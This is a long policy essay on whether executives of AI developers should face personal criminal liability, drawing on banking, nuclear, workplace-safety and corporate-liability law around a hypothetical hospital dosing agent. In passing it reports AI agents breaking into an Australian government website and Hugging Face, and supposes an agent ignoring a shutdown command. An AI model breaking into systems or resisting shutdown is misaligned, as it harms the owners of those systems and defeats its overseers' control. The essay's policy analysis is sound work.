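In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system before it was ready, and many of them could not get into their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined the former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not made sure the bank obtained enough evidence that the supplier was ready to run the system. The regulator didn't have to prove that he knew the system would fail. Under a similar rule for AI, a chief executive who relied on a report that marked a system as safe could face a penalty, but only a fine or a ban.

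Section 36 of the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013* goes further and creates a crime that applies when a decision about how the business is run causes the institution to fail. A senior manager commits it by taking or agreeing to the decision, or by failing to take available steps to stop it, while aware of a risk that it might cause the failure. The manager's conduct must also have fallen far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in that position. The maximum sentence is seven years, according to Doyle's *The Reckless Senior Banker*.

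No one is publicly known to have been charged under section 36. Lawyers doubted the section's value from the start. 2 Hare Court's *Prosecuting bankers under the banking reform act 2013* questioned whether it would improve bankers' conduct, and City A.M.'s *Jail bankers for failure* (2016) called it an "unworkable paper tiger" on the day it took effect. But few British banks have failed since then. The British arm of Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, and the obvious cause was a run on its American parent.

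The critics are still probably right. Banks tend to fail after many decisions by many people, often during a wider panic, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove that any one decision caused the failure. Section 36 identifies the possible defendants in advance but leaves the hardest questions for the trial. A similar offence for AI decisions that cause a catastrophe would also let the chief executive with the green tick escape conviction, because she was not aware of the risk. The responsibilities map is a better model because, in the hospital example, it would at least show whose job it was to approve the removal of a dose limit.

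### Answering the regulator

The *Online Safety Act 2023* regulates social media, search engines and some other online services in Britain. The regulator, Ofcom, can send a company an information notice demanding, for example, its assessment of the risks to children. In the notice, Ofcom can require the company to name a senior manager who is in a position to make sure it complies. If the company fails to comply, it commits an offence, and so does the manager if they did not take all reasonable steps to prevent it.

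While the Act was still a bill, Fountain Court (2023), a set of London barristers, called this a "highly unusual form" of individual criminal liability. A manager can be guilty without wanting the company to ignore Ofcom, or even knowing that it had. But a manager has a defence if they did not know the company had named them, or were not really a senior manager.

The penalty for simply failing to answer an Ofcom notice is a fine. Falsifying information, destroying it, or encrypting it so that Ofcom could not read it could lead to two years in prison, according to a Global Partners Digital briefing on the bill (2023). Prosecution is meant to be an alternative to Ofcom's own penalties, so once Ofcom has fined a company for ignoring a notice, nobody can prosecute the company for the same failure. Ofcom has used fines so far. The law firm Kingsley Napley describes one of £20,000 on a file-sharing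 service in December 2025.

Breaking the Act's safety duties is not generally a crime. Ofcom must first investigate and issue a confirmation decision, which tells the company what it did wrong and can order it to take specific steps. Failing to take those steps without a reasonable excuse is an offence if they concern child sexual abuse material or certain duties to protect children. RPC's *Criminal Liability for Senior Managers under the Online Safety Act* notes that officers can also be liable if the company commits an offence with their consent or connivance or through their neglect. Section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work Act contains the same rule.

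This sequence suits AI because experts disagree about what counts as an adequate safeguard. The crime is disobeying a specific order, so the executive does not have to guess what a vague standard requires. Suppose a regulator learned of the 3 dangerous doses and ordered the company to restore the dose limit. An executive who kept the agent running without it could not plausibly claim that she misunderstood her duty. But the regulator can give that order only if it knows about the doses, so it needs the information offences as well. If it learns of the problem only after a patient dies, the order can protect only later patients.

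### Reporting defects in nuclear parts

American nuclear rules make executives report bad news instead of vouching for anything. They apply to companies that build or run nuclear facilities and to those that supply safety-related parts and services. The eCFR's *Part 21—Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* sets out the timetable:

1. When staff document a departure from the technical requirements that might be dangerous, the company has 60 days to work out whether it could create a substantial safety hazard. If it needs longer, it must send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) an interim report.
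2. If there is a hazard, staff must tell a director or responsible officer within 5 working days of finishing that evaluation.
3. The director or officer must notify the NRC within 2 days of being told, and in writing within 30.

A responsible officer is the president, a vice-president or anyone else with executive authority over the activity. Officers may ask someone else to make the report, but they remain responsible for it. They must report once they have information "reasonably indicating" a defect, even without proof. An officer who "knowingly and consciously" fails to report faces a civil penalty. Wilfully breaking the rule is a crime, generally punishable by up to two years in prison under the Atomic Energy Act.

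Some of the details suit AI well. A supplier that finds a problem but cannot tell whether it is dangerous must inform its customers within 5 working days so that they can find out. The developer of a general-purpose model is often in this position, because it may not know that a customer has connected the model to a drug pump. Suppliers of ordinary off-the-shelf parts are exempt. A company that wants to use such a part in a nuclear plant's safety system must first check that it is good enough, and whoever does the checking must report defects. Under a similar rule, a firm that built a hospital agent on a general-purpose model would have to test the model for that use and report what went wrong.

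But this timetable would be too slow for AI. The 60 days start only when somebody completes the paperwork that identifies the problem, so a company gains time by writing it up late. If the two patients in the hospital example died a week apart, the company could still be evaluating the first death when the second patient was connected to the pump. An AI rule would need to require an immediate warning to customers, followed by a fuller report.

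### Does signing change behaviour?

The evidence is limited and comes almost entirely from accounting. Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed more than 120 studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Companies' financial reporting seemed to have improved, but the research could not establish that the Act was responsible. Even if it was, the signature requirement may not have caused the improvement, because the Act also created a new regulator for auditors and made companies pay those auditors to check their internal controls.

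Florida State University (2007) describes a study by Bruce Haslem and two colleagues, who found that certification did not sway investors. "The market had already sorted out which were good or bad," Haslem said. This suggests that investors learned little new from the signatures, at least about large companies that many analysts follow. The finding doesn't show whether executives checked their figures more carefully before signing. Outsiders know much less about an unreleased AI model than about a listed company's finances, so they might learn more from an AI certificate.

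Some companies seem to have changed their methods more than their aims. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys reported in 2008 that after the Act passed, American firms relied less on accounting adjustments to make their profits look better and more on real business decisions, such as cutting research spending. Auditors find such decisions harder to challenge. Australian firms showed a similar shift when certification was compulsory there. An AI company could do the equivalent by choosing tests that its model was likely to pass, then truthfully certifying the results.

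Compliance can also protect executives from blame. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore found that companies that had to correct their published accounts were more likely to replace their chief executive if they were exempt from section 404, the Act's rule on internal controls. They argue that following strict rules makes a company look respectable, so it faces less pressure to punish anyone. That is plausible, though the exempt companies were generally smaller and may have differed in other ways.

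Coates and Srinivasan also point out that Sarbanes-Oxley lets a company keep bad controls if it admits that they are bad, and relies on investors to react. Hospitals might likewise refuse to buy the AI agent if its certificate disclosed 3 dangerous doses. Disclosure works much less well for a model that could help someone make a nerve agent, because most of the people at risk are not customers.

### What could an AI executive truthfully sign?

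A useful certificate would be about facts that the company controls and an investigator can check. For the hospital agent, it might read:

1. The company ran the tests listed in the annex on the version it is releasing.
2. The annex gives all the results, including 3 dangerous doses in 2,000 simulated cases.
3. The safeguards listed in the annex are switched on in this version. The annex also lists any that staff removed, with the date and the name of the person who gave the instruction.
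4. The annex includes all written advice from the safety lead about whether to release.
5. I have read the annex, and the people who did the work have signed for their parts of it.

The first statement would be false if the engineer deleted the dose limit after the tests, because the company would have released a different version from the one it tested.

No executive could truthfully sign a statement that the agent is safe, even after a perfect set of tests. If none of the 2,000 simulated cases had produced a dangerous dose, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15% at 95% confidence, the same rate the company found. Certifying a general-purpose model is harder still, because nobody can list everything its users will ask it to do. SB 1047's perjury clause drew objections partly because it mixed checkable facts with judgements about safety.

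The executive could instead certify that she believes the agent is safe enough to release. A prosecutor would then have to prove that she didn't believe it, which would be difficult unless she had admitted this in a private message. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a civil case about statements to investors, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. A statement of belief would therefore add little unless it included the test results.

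### Who would sign in the hospital example?

The chief executive should sign the whole certificate, because she approved the release and could have refused. She could not truthfully sign the fifth statement after seeing only a green tick. If she read the annex, she would know about the dangerous doses and the missing limit, and could no longer rely on the ignorance that might save her from a manslaughter conviction under *Rose* and *Kuddus*. If she signed without reading the annex, the company's records might show that she never opened it.

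She might also read it, sign truthfully and release the agent anyway. Signing would then not be a crime, but the certificate would be the best evidence in a prosecution for manslaughter or endangerment. A certification offence therefore works best alongside those older offences and cannot replace them.

The safety lead should sign only for the test results and the advice to delay. If safety leads had to certify a release they had no power over, they would face the same risk as the nominated individual for automated vehicles, who may have to answer for what other people concealed.

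If a manager kept the dangerous doses out of the annex, the chief executive might sign a false certificate in good faith. She could argue, as Scrushy did, that she didn't know about the deception, and in her case it would be true. If US federal law required the certificate, however, prosecutors could charge the manager with wilfully causing the false certification.

The engineer should sign a short statement of what they changed and who told them to. The statement would expose them if they lied, but it would also protect them by recording the instruction to remove the dose limit, in case the person who gave it later denied it.

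## Does the threat of prison make companies safer?

Researchers have not shown that threatening executives with prison makes companies safer. The evidence is stronger for inspections and for publicizing violations. The most useful test is in South Korea, where chief executives have faced prison since 2022 if they neglect their safety duties and a worker dies. Deaths there changed little until 2026, when they fell sharply for reasons that are still disputed. Punishment may also discourage people from reporting mistakes, though most of the evidence for this comes from simple before-and-after counts.

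### Why a likely sentence can deter more than a long one

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of deterrence in 1968. In this model, a person considering a crime obeys the law if the expected punishment, which is its probability multiplied by its severity, is greater than what she would gain.

Suppose the chief executive in the hospital example would earn a $500,000 bonus by releasing the agent early, and would pay $10,000 to avoid each day in prison. Under one law, she has a 1% chance of serving ten years. That is an expected 36.5 days, which she would pay $365,000 to avoid, so she takes the risk. Under another law, she has a 40% chance of serving six months. That is an expected 73 days, which she would pay $730,000 to avoid, so she waits, even though the sentence is one-twentieth as long.

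Real executives probably discount long sentences even more than this. A conviction can end a career whatever the sentence, so the first month in prison hurts more than the hundredth. Punishment may also be many years away. NYU's *How to Punish a Corporation* adds that potential offenders tend to underestimate their chances of being caught, though it warns that research on street crime may not apply to companies. But an executive who is terrified of prison might find even a 1% chance of ten years unacceptable.

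If an offence requires a death, the chance of punishment is smaller still. Suppose 1 in 20 rushed releases kills somebody, and an executive goes to prison after 1 in 10 of those deaths. An executive who rushes a release then has a 1 in 200 chance of prison, and she may believe her product is safer than average. An offence that punishes endangerment, such as Italy's article 437-bis, allows prosecution before anyone dies, but only if someone discovers the danger in time.

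### Studies of penalties, inspections and publicity

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) combined earlier studies of how laws, penalties and regulation affect corporate crime. In ten estimates that compared companies at a single point in time, punitive sanctions had an average correlation of 0.08 with less offending (95% confidence interval -0.02 to 0.18). Eleven estimates for individuals averaged 0.03. Neither average was statistically significant, and a correlation of 0.08 would explain less than 1% of the differences in offending between companies.

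Combinations of measures did slightly better, with correlations of about 0.11 for companies and 0.10 for individuals, both statistically significant. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) reaches a similar conclusion from 80 estimates in 58 studies and recommends mixing consistent inspections, education and penalties. Prison could be part of that mix as a last resort, but it would not replace inspectors.

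We can't tell from these reviews whether the threat of prison makes companies safer. The punitive sanctions they cover include fines, so the results are weak evidence about imprisoning executives in particular. Regulators also tend to punish the worst companies, which could hide a deterrent effect. But Simpson and colleagues found that less rigorous studies tended to report stronger deterrence, so better research might find an even smaller effect.

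A few studies of workplace safety come much closer to proving cause and effect. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) studied dangerous industries in California, where the safety regulator chose some workplaces for inspection at random, so differences in injuries can be attributed to the inspections. They compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales.

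Johnson (2020) later studied publicity, in *Regulation by Shaming*. From 2009, the US workplace safety agency OSHA usually issued a press release if a company's penalties exceeded a cutoff, often $40,000. Companies just above and just below the cutoff were otherwise much alike, so Johnson could isolate the effect of the press release. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres. He estimated that OSHA would need 210 inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release.

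Hans Christensen and colleagues (2017) found that injuries fell by about 13% at mines owned by listed companies after Congress required those companies to include safety violations in their financial reports, even though the violations were already public. They compared these mines with mines whose owners did not have to do this. The comparison shows the requirement's effect only if injuries in both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

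An executive's trial also attracts publicity, so prosecutions might deter other companies partly through shame. None of these studies tested that.

### South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act

The *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021) requires whoever has overall authority over a business, or equivalent authority over its safety, to provide the staff and budget for a safety management system, prevent accidents from recurring and comply with government safety orders. If a breach causes a death, that person faces at least one year in prison, a fine of up to 1 billion won (about $700,000), or both. The company can be fined up to 5 billion won unless it took proper care.

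The Act took effect in January 2022 for businesses with at least 50 employees, and two years later for those with 5 to 49. Smaller businesses are exempt.

The Act also covers deaths caused by defective products, with the same penalties. Prosecutors could try to use this provision in the hospital example, but the Act defines a product as movable property. The company could argue that software is not movable property, though that argument would be harder to make if it sold the agent built into a pump.

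Few executives have gone to prison. By August 2024, courts had convicted in all 22 cases they had decided, but only three cases led to prison terms for chief executives, according to The Asia Business Daily's *86% of CEOs Violating the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Receive Suspended Sentences*. A year later, the National Assembly's research service examined 1,252 cases and found 73% still unresolved. It also found that 85.7% of sentences were suspended, compared with 36.5% in ordinary criminal cases, and that the average fine was about 73 million won ($50,000), according to The Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee*. The acquittal rate was 10.7%, more than three times the usual rate.

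The number of people indicted rose from 12 in 2022 to 185 in 2025, according to Herald Business' *National Assembly Library publishes data report on serious industrial accidents* (2026). But in terms of Becker's model, the Act carried severe penalties while the chance of prison stayed low.

The person at the top is also difficult to convict. Two days after the Act took effect, a Sampyo Industries quarry collapsed. Prosecutors charged the chairman, Jeong Do-won, alleging that he had encouraged a dangerous digging method. In February 2026 a judge acquitted him, as The Asia Business Daily's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act Sways Amid Acquittals and Sentence Reductions* describes. Sampyo had a separate chief executive who controlled the safety staff and budget, and prosecutors could not show that Jeong had stopped him from doing his job. They have appealed.

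### The Aricell fire

On 24 June 2024, a fire at Aricell's lithium battery factory in Hwaseong killed 23 workers. In September 2025 a court sentenced the chief executive, Park Soon-kwan, and his son, who ran operations, to 15 years each. Park's sentence was the heaviest yet under South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act, according to KBS World's *Aricell Chief Sentenced to 15 Years for Hwaseong Factory Fire* (2025).

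Park claimed he was chief executive in name only, but the courts held him responsible. In April 2026 an appeal court cut his sentence to four years and his son's to seven. The Korea Herald's *Aricell CEO's sentence cut to 4 years in deadly fire case* reports that the judges found too little evidence that Park had handed much of the business to his son to avoid liability.

The appeal court also overturned some charges about emergency exits. Almost all the victims were on the second floor, where partitions separated the work area from the exit. But the judges read the regulations as requiring an emergency exit for each building, not each floor, and found no clear legal definition of an emergency passageway. They also took into account the family's compensation settlements with relatives of the dead. The Supreme Court upheld the reduced sentences on 20 October 2026, according to The Korea Times'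 *Battery CEO's 4-year sentence upheld over fire that killed 23, mostly foreigners* (2026).

The case shows that a chief executive can go to prison for failing to check for hazards and prepare for a serious accident. The Supreme Court agreed that Aricell's rules for assessing risk did not properly address lithium explosions. But the dispute over the exits shows that a broad duty on executives may depend on detailed technical rules. An AI company could exploit similar gaps in the rules for AI, which regulators have had far less time to write than the rules for fire exits.

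### Did deaths fall in South Korea?

The labour ministry's figures exclude deaths where the employer clearly broke no law. By that count, deaths fell modestly until 2024, rose slightly in 2025 and fell sharply in 2026.

| Year | Deaths in January to September | Deaths in the whole year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 510 | 644 |
| 2023 | 459 | 598 |
| 2024 | 443 | 589 |
| 2025 | 457 | 605 |
| 2026 | 366 | Not yet available |

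This series began in the year the Act took effect, so it cannot show the earlier trend. An older series, based on compensation claims, shows that workplaces were becoming safer long before the Act. *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (Kang, 2022) reports that the death rate fell from 15.6 per 100,000 workers in 2000 to 4.3 in 2021.

Deaths in the compensation series have not fallen since. There were 828 in 2021 and 872 in 2025, according to Kang and Financial News (2026). Officials say the latest increase is mainly due to more approved claims from people who are not conventional employees, so even this comparison is imperfect.

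In the best available study, Park, Woo and Lee used national data from 2017 to 2023 to compare businesses covered by the Act with those not yet covered. They found no statistically significant reduction in injuries or deaths. Occupational disease did fall in construction, but many such diseases take years to develop, so such a quick effect from the Act would be surprising. This comparison is better than a before-and-after count, but the study covers only the Act's first two years, when courts had decided very few cases. Small businesses may also have started preparing before the Act applied to them, which would make its effect look smaller.

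The figures for small businesses are more encouraging. Among those with 5 to 49 employees, Herald Business reports an average of 371 fatal accidents a year in the two years before the Act covered them and 345 in the two years after, a fall of 7%. At businesses too small for the Act to cover, deaths rose between 2024 and 2025. One would expect this pattern if the Act worked, but very small firms differ from larger ones in many ways, and nobody has ruled out other explanations.

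The 2026 fall in deaths is also hard to interpret. Segye Ilbo's *산재 사망 첫 300명대… 강력규제 통했나* reports that the number of insured construction workers had fallen for 38 months in a row, which would reduce deaths without making sites safer. A ministry official replied that the number of construction sites had increased. The government had also declared a "war on industrial accidents" in 2025 and threatened companies with heavy financial penalties, so prison was not the only new threat.

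If fear of a sentence like Park's had caused the fall, factories should have become safer too. Instead, deaths at manufacturers with at least 50 employees rose from 55 to 72, according to *산재 사망 역대 최저인데…화재·폭발 사망은 46% 늘었다* (이, 2026). Two disasters account for about 19 of those deaths, so the increase may not last, but it is hard to see a deterrent effect in these numbers.

President Lee Jae Myung has said that punishing people after an accident has little effect. He wants heavy penalties for companies that neglect precautions, so that the neglect costs them more than it saves. A law promulgated on 20 October 2026 will allow fines of up to 5% of operating profit, but only after at least three of a company's workers have died in a year.

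### Australia's industrial manslaughter laws

Every Australian state and territory now has an industrial manslaughter offence. The Australian Capital Territory created the first in 2004, Queensland followed in 2017 and Tasmania was the last in 2024. The maximum prison sentence is 20 years in Queensland, 25 in Victoria and New South Wales, and life in the Northern Territory. Prosecutors generally have to prove that negligence or recklessness caused a death.

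As in Britain, many of the early cases involved small firms. In 2020 a Queensland court fined Brisbane Auto Recycling A$3 million after an unlicensed forklift driver reversed into a worker and killed him. Its two directors received suspended sentences for reckless conduct, a lesser offence. In 2022 Jeffrey Owen became the first individual convicted of industrial manslaughter in Queensland, after a generator fell from his forklift and killed a friend who was helping him. He received a five-year prison sentence, suspended after 18 months.

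No controlled study of these laws' effect on deaths appears to exist. Researchers could compare states, because they adopted the laws at different times, but the death counts are small. In a state with 40 deaths a year, chance alone would typically move the total by about six. A law that prevented 10% of those deaths would save four lives a year, an effect that could take many years of data to detect.

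National figures show little obvious effect from the laws. Australia's rate of fatal work injuries had already roughly halved before Queensland passed its law, from about 3 per 100,000 workers in 2007 to about 1.5 in 2016. In 2024 it was about 1.3. This comparison cannot show whether the rate would have stopped falling without the new offences.

### Does punishment discourage people from reporting mistakes?

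Safety specialists worry that people will hide mistakes if admitting them could lead to prison. Aviation regulators have therefore offered some protection. Since the 1970s, American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to NASA's confidential reporting system have usually avoided a penalty from the aviation regulator. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

Denmark passed a law in 2001 that protected air traffic controllers from punishment for most incidents they reported. The number of reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. But the law also made it an offence not to report, so immunity may not explain the whole increase. In the Netherlands, reporting seems to have fallen after prosecutors charged three controllers over a 1998 near-collision at Amsterdam's airport. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, writes in *Just Culture* that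 controllers' reports fell by half the following year. Both are before-and-after counts from single organisations, though changes this large are unlikely to be chance.

In medicine, the argument centres on the case of Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a junior doctor in Leicester. In February 2011 she failed to recognise that six-year-old Jack Adcock had sepsis, and he died. She had recently returned from maternity leave and was covering for absent colleagues, and a computer failure delayed his test results. A jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter in 2015, and she received a two-year suspended sentence. The High Court struck her off the medical register in January 2018, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in August.

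Many doctors believed that prosecutors had used her written reflections on the case as evidence against her. Her professional defence organisation said the jury never saw them. Even so, because of this belief, some trainees, who are expected to write honestly about their mistakes, said they would stop doing so.

The government asked Norman Williams, a surgeon, to review how the law of manslaughter applied to healthcare. His June 2018 report recommended that the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, lose its right to appeal against its own tribunals' decisions and its power to demand doctors' reflective notes. He did not recommend protecting those notes from the courts. He also wanted clearer guidance on how bad a mistake must be to count as manslaughter. He heard plenty of evidence that doctors were afraid, but he did not measure whether they reported fewer errors or whether patients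 suffered as a result.

South Korean employers were probably already hiding many injuries before the 2021 Act. In 2014, the country recorded non-fatal injuries for 0.53% of workers, compared with an average of 2.7% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, yet it had the highest rate of deaths, according to *Mining Hidden Knowledge About Illegal Compensation for Occupational Injury*. Deaths are much harder to hide, so they are a better guide to whether the Act works.

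Companies can also respond by protecting the boss. Soon after the Act took effect, workers described preparing "bulletproof documents", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss*. This evidence is anecdotal, but the response is predictable under a law that judges executives partly by their safety systems. *Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?* (Park and Hahn, 2024) presents a theoretical model in which stricter liability for managers does not always reduce accidents. The result depends on how much control managers have over workers. A chief executive's fear of prison would not protect patients if an engineer could remove a dose limit without her finding out.

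### Do executives take fewer risks?

The best-known evidence on executives' caution comes from studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Leonce Bargeron, Kenneth Lehn and Chad Zutter (2010) compared American companies with British and Canadian ones before and after the law passed in 2002. The American companies cut their investment and research spending relative to the others and held more cash. The comparison rules out causes that affected all three countries equally, but not events specific to the United States, such as the aftermath of the Enron scandal.

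Rui Albuquerque and Julie Zhu (2019) used a narrower test. They compared small companies, which were exempt for several years from the Act's rule on internal controls, with slightly larger companies that had to comply. They found no evidence that the rule discouraged risk-taking. Their design is more convincing on cause and effect, but it doesn't test the threat of prison, because that threat applied to executives of small and large companies alike.

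Neither study measured safety. A company that spends less on research might abandon a dangerous product or work that would have made an existing product safer.

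## Would personal liability make AI developers safer or hold them back?

Personal criminal liability would probably make AI developers safer if it punished executives for lying to regulators, disobeying safety orders or releasing systems they knew were dangerous. If it also punished honest mistakes, it could make developers less safe, because an executive might protect herself by learning as little as possible about a system's dangers. Both claims are predictions, since no prosecutor appears to have charged anyone with releasing an unsafe AI system, and studies of other industries provide little evidence about the effect of prison in particular.

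### The case for personal liability

Damages are a weak deterrent against a catastrophe that would cost more than the company responsible is worth. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung point out that a court cannot make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion plans a release with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $1 billion, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the danger. The threat of prison doesn't depend on how much the company can pay, and its chief executive can't insure against a prison sentence.

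Van der Merwe and his co-authors would rather fill this gap with safety rules that apply before release, which is the best reply to the argument for prison. Punishment is also limited, because an executive can face nothing worse than a life sentence whether the catastrophe kills a thousand people or a million. Van der Merwe and his co-authors also worry that lawsuits would leave the most overconfident companies releasing the most. Prison has the same weakness, since it won't deter an executive who mistakenly believes her model is safe, while a compulsory safety test would apply whatever she believed.

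Another argument for personal liability is that shareholders pay a company's fine, while the people who decided on the release may lose very little. Giorgos Tsetis (2026), in *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, calls corporate penalties "just another line item". He co-founded a company that sells hair-growth supplements and now invests in Anthropic and xAI. He wants consequences for leaders who knowingly ship dangerous systems, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems from regulators, but doesn't say whether these should be civil or criminal. He says that personal liability for his supplements kept him awake at night and gave him a reason to make sure he heard about problems early.

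That is one founder's recollection, and it doesn't show that his customers came to less harm. In *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021), the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis also defends making shareholders pay, because they share in the profits when things go well. Many founders own a large part of their companies, so a big enough fine would hurt them too. But fining the company is an indirect way to influence the one person who can stop a release, particularly if she expects to leave before the company pays.

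AI developers also say openly that their products could be extremely dangerous. Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its stock market flotation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. It seems odd that people who say this face less personal risk than someone who sells supplements. Voluntary promises are not an adequate substitute for personal liability. In *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, Krishnan (2026) reports Senator Richard Blumenthal's objection that companies could stop being "morally bound" by the safety pledge they had made at the White House.

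A prospectus is weak evidence of guilt because companies list every risk they can think of so that investors cannot say later that they weren't warned. If prosecutors relied on these warnings, companies would soon stop publishing them.

### The case against it

A court judging a release would have no settled standard to apply. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, there is little if any case law on companies that develop general-purpose models. Expert witnesses may not solve the problem, because many leading researchers have close professional and social ties to the companies. In *Humans or robots?*, Taylor (2026) reports that Avinash Singh, an Australian lawyer, doubts whether criminal law is suited to AI behaviour that nobody can predict.

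This is a good reason not to imprison people for ordinary negligence. It matters less if the offence covers only conduct that hardly anyone would defend, such as deleting a dose limit without replacing it. Legislators could also write specific duties, such as testing a model for misuse and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

Liability could also discourage companies from looking for risks. Van der Merwe and his colleagues warn that a developer may avoid investigating or documenting a risk if the record could later help prove negligence. *Rose* creates a similar incentive in England. Large developers are unlikely to stop testing altogether, because they need to know what they are selling. They might instead discuss bad results by telephone, or involve lawyers to try to keep the discussion confidential. Legislators could respond by making the important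 tests compulsory and letting a company use them as evidence that it took care.

Safety staff have reason to fear that executives would shift the blame onto them. A chief executive worried about prison could require the safety lead to approve every release, then say that she had relied on an expert. The law can prevent much of this by punishing only people who had the power to stop the release. Safety leads with a veto could still be prosecuted, and some might refuse the job or demand much higher pay.

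Researchers would be less likely to leave if the law covered only those who decide on releases. Some careful researchers might even prefer to work for an executive who could not safely ignore them. But if the law covered anyone who helps to build a system, researchers might leave, because skilled engineers can easily find work that carries no risk of prison.

A developer that moved abroad would not necessarily escape liability, since a country can apply its law to any company that sells products or harms people there, but bringing an executive to trial is harder. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics. If Australia made such a failure a crime, it would still have trouble extraditing an American executive, because extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries. Companies might therefore move their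 riskiest tests to places with weaker laws, even if they kept selling everywhere.

Open-weight developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and they cannot monitor the copies or switch them off. If the law punished them for whatever their users did, any company with much to lose might stop releasing open models. But a law that punished only developers who kept control would give companies an incentive to publish dangerous models. The fairest approach is to judge the decision to publish by what the developer knew at the time, including that it could never recall the model.

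Opponents in Washington worry most about China. An opinion article in RedState, a conservative news site, warns that heavy liability would have a "chilling effect" on American developers, and quotes Senator Joni Ernst's concern about falling behind China. The article compares liability for AI hacking to blaming a carmaker when robbers escape in one of its cars. The comparison is fair when a criminal misuses a model, but it doesn't fit the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because no criminal was directing them.

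The worry about China is reasonable if a law would delay most releases for months, but punishing lies would cause almost no delay. Chinese companies that sold AI in the United States would also have to follow American law, though prosecutors could do little about a Chinese model that people downloaded for free. Some industry leaders accept that a delay may be worthwhile. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a controlled slowdown, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed, according to Tom's Hardware. They would presumably want their rivals to slow down too.

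The only evidence for these objections comes from other industries. It gives some support to the fear that people will report fewer problems, and it is mixed on whether companies take fewer risks. The predictions about researchers, moves abroad and China are based only on argument.

### Would punishing the company work better?

Slabe proposes a new offence that would convict the company rather than its executives. He models it on the British offence of failing to prevent fraud, and a prosecutor would have to prove two things:

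1. An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by the statute.
2. The company developed the system and deployed it, which includes using it internally.

The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm. Slabe describes this as a negligence offence in which the defendant bears the burden of proof. He thinks the company should bear it because it has the evidence. American courts would probably accept this arrangement. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court let a state require a murder defendant to prove a partial defence.

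The offence would cover both the hospital example and the break-in at Hugging Face. The hospital supplier would have to explain why it deleted a working dose limit after seeing three dangerous doses. It would not matter whether the chief executive had read the memo, or who had instructed the engineer. Unlike the rule in *Rose*, the offence would encourage testing, because a company with no test records would struggle to prove it had been careful.

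It has gaps, though. Nobody could bring a case until the harm passed the threshold, so a company whose agent nearly killed someone would escape liability. So would a hospital that carelessly deployed somebody else's agent, because it had not developed the agent. An open-weight developer might count as having deployed its model by releasing it publicly, and would then have to defend safeguards that any user could remove.

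Australia may adopt something similar. In November 2026 its government accepted a review that suggested an offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Singh reads the proposal as covering individuals as well as companies. The government has committed only to considering the idea. It has not published draft legislation, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

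Diamantis would adapt the existing law instead. Under respondeat superior, a company answers for its employees because it controls them and benefits from their work. He argues that an algorithm's acts should count as the company's for the same reasons, if the company substantially controls the algorithm and substantially benefits from it. Signs of control include designing, monitoring and changing the algorithm, and being able to override it or shut it down. By this test, the law would treat Uber itself as having struck Elaine Herzberg. In *Employed Algorithms* (2022), Diamantis develops the idea further and proposes that a company be liable for such an algorithm as it would be for a human employee.

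The hospital supplier designed the agent, could update it and made money from it, so the two overdoses would be the company's own acts. A manslaughter conviction would also require a guilty mind, which the agent does not have. Diamantis would let a court infer the company's state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct. Three dangerous doses in testing and two deaths might be such a pattern, especially if the company left the agent running after the first death.

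Slabe objects that such patterns can be hard to prove. Respondeat superior is also a poor foundation. It ignores a company's safeguards, and Thomas (2021) argues in *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad—Worse, It's Too Narrow* that it covers too much conduct and misses too much. Diamantis largely agrees. In his 2021 article, he used his test only to identify the company's acts and left its fault to a separate theory. His test may also reward bad engineering, because a developer whose agent ignored a shutdown command could argue that it no longer controlled the agent.

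Slabe's offence seems the better of the two, because the court would examine the company's precautions and would not have to decide what a piece of software intended. But judges could adopt Diamantis's approach without waiting for Congress.

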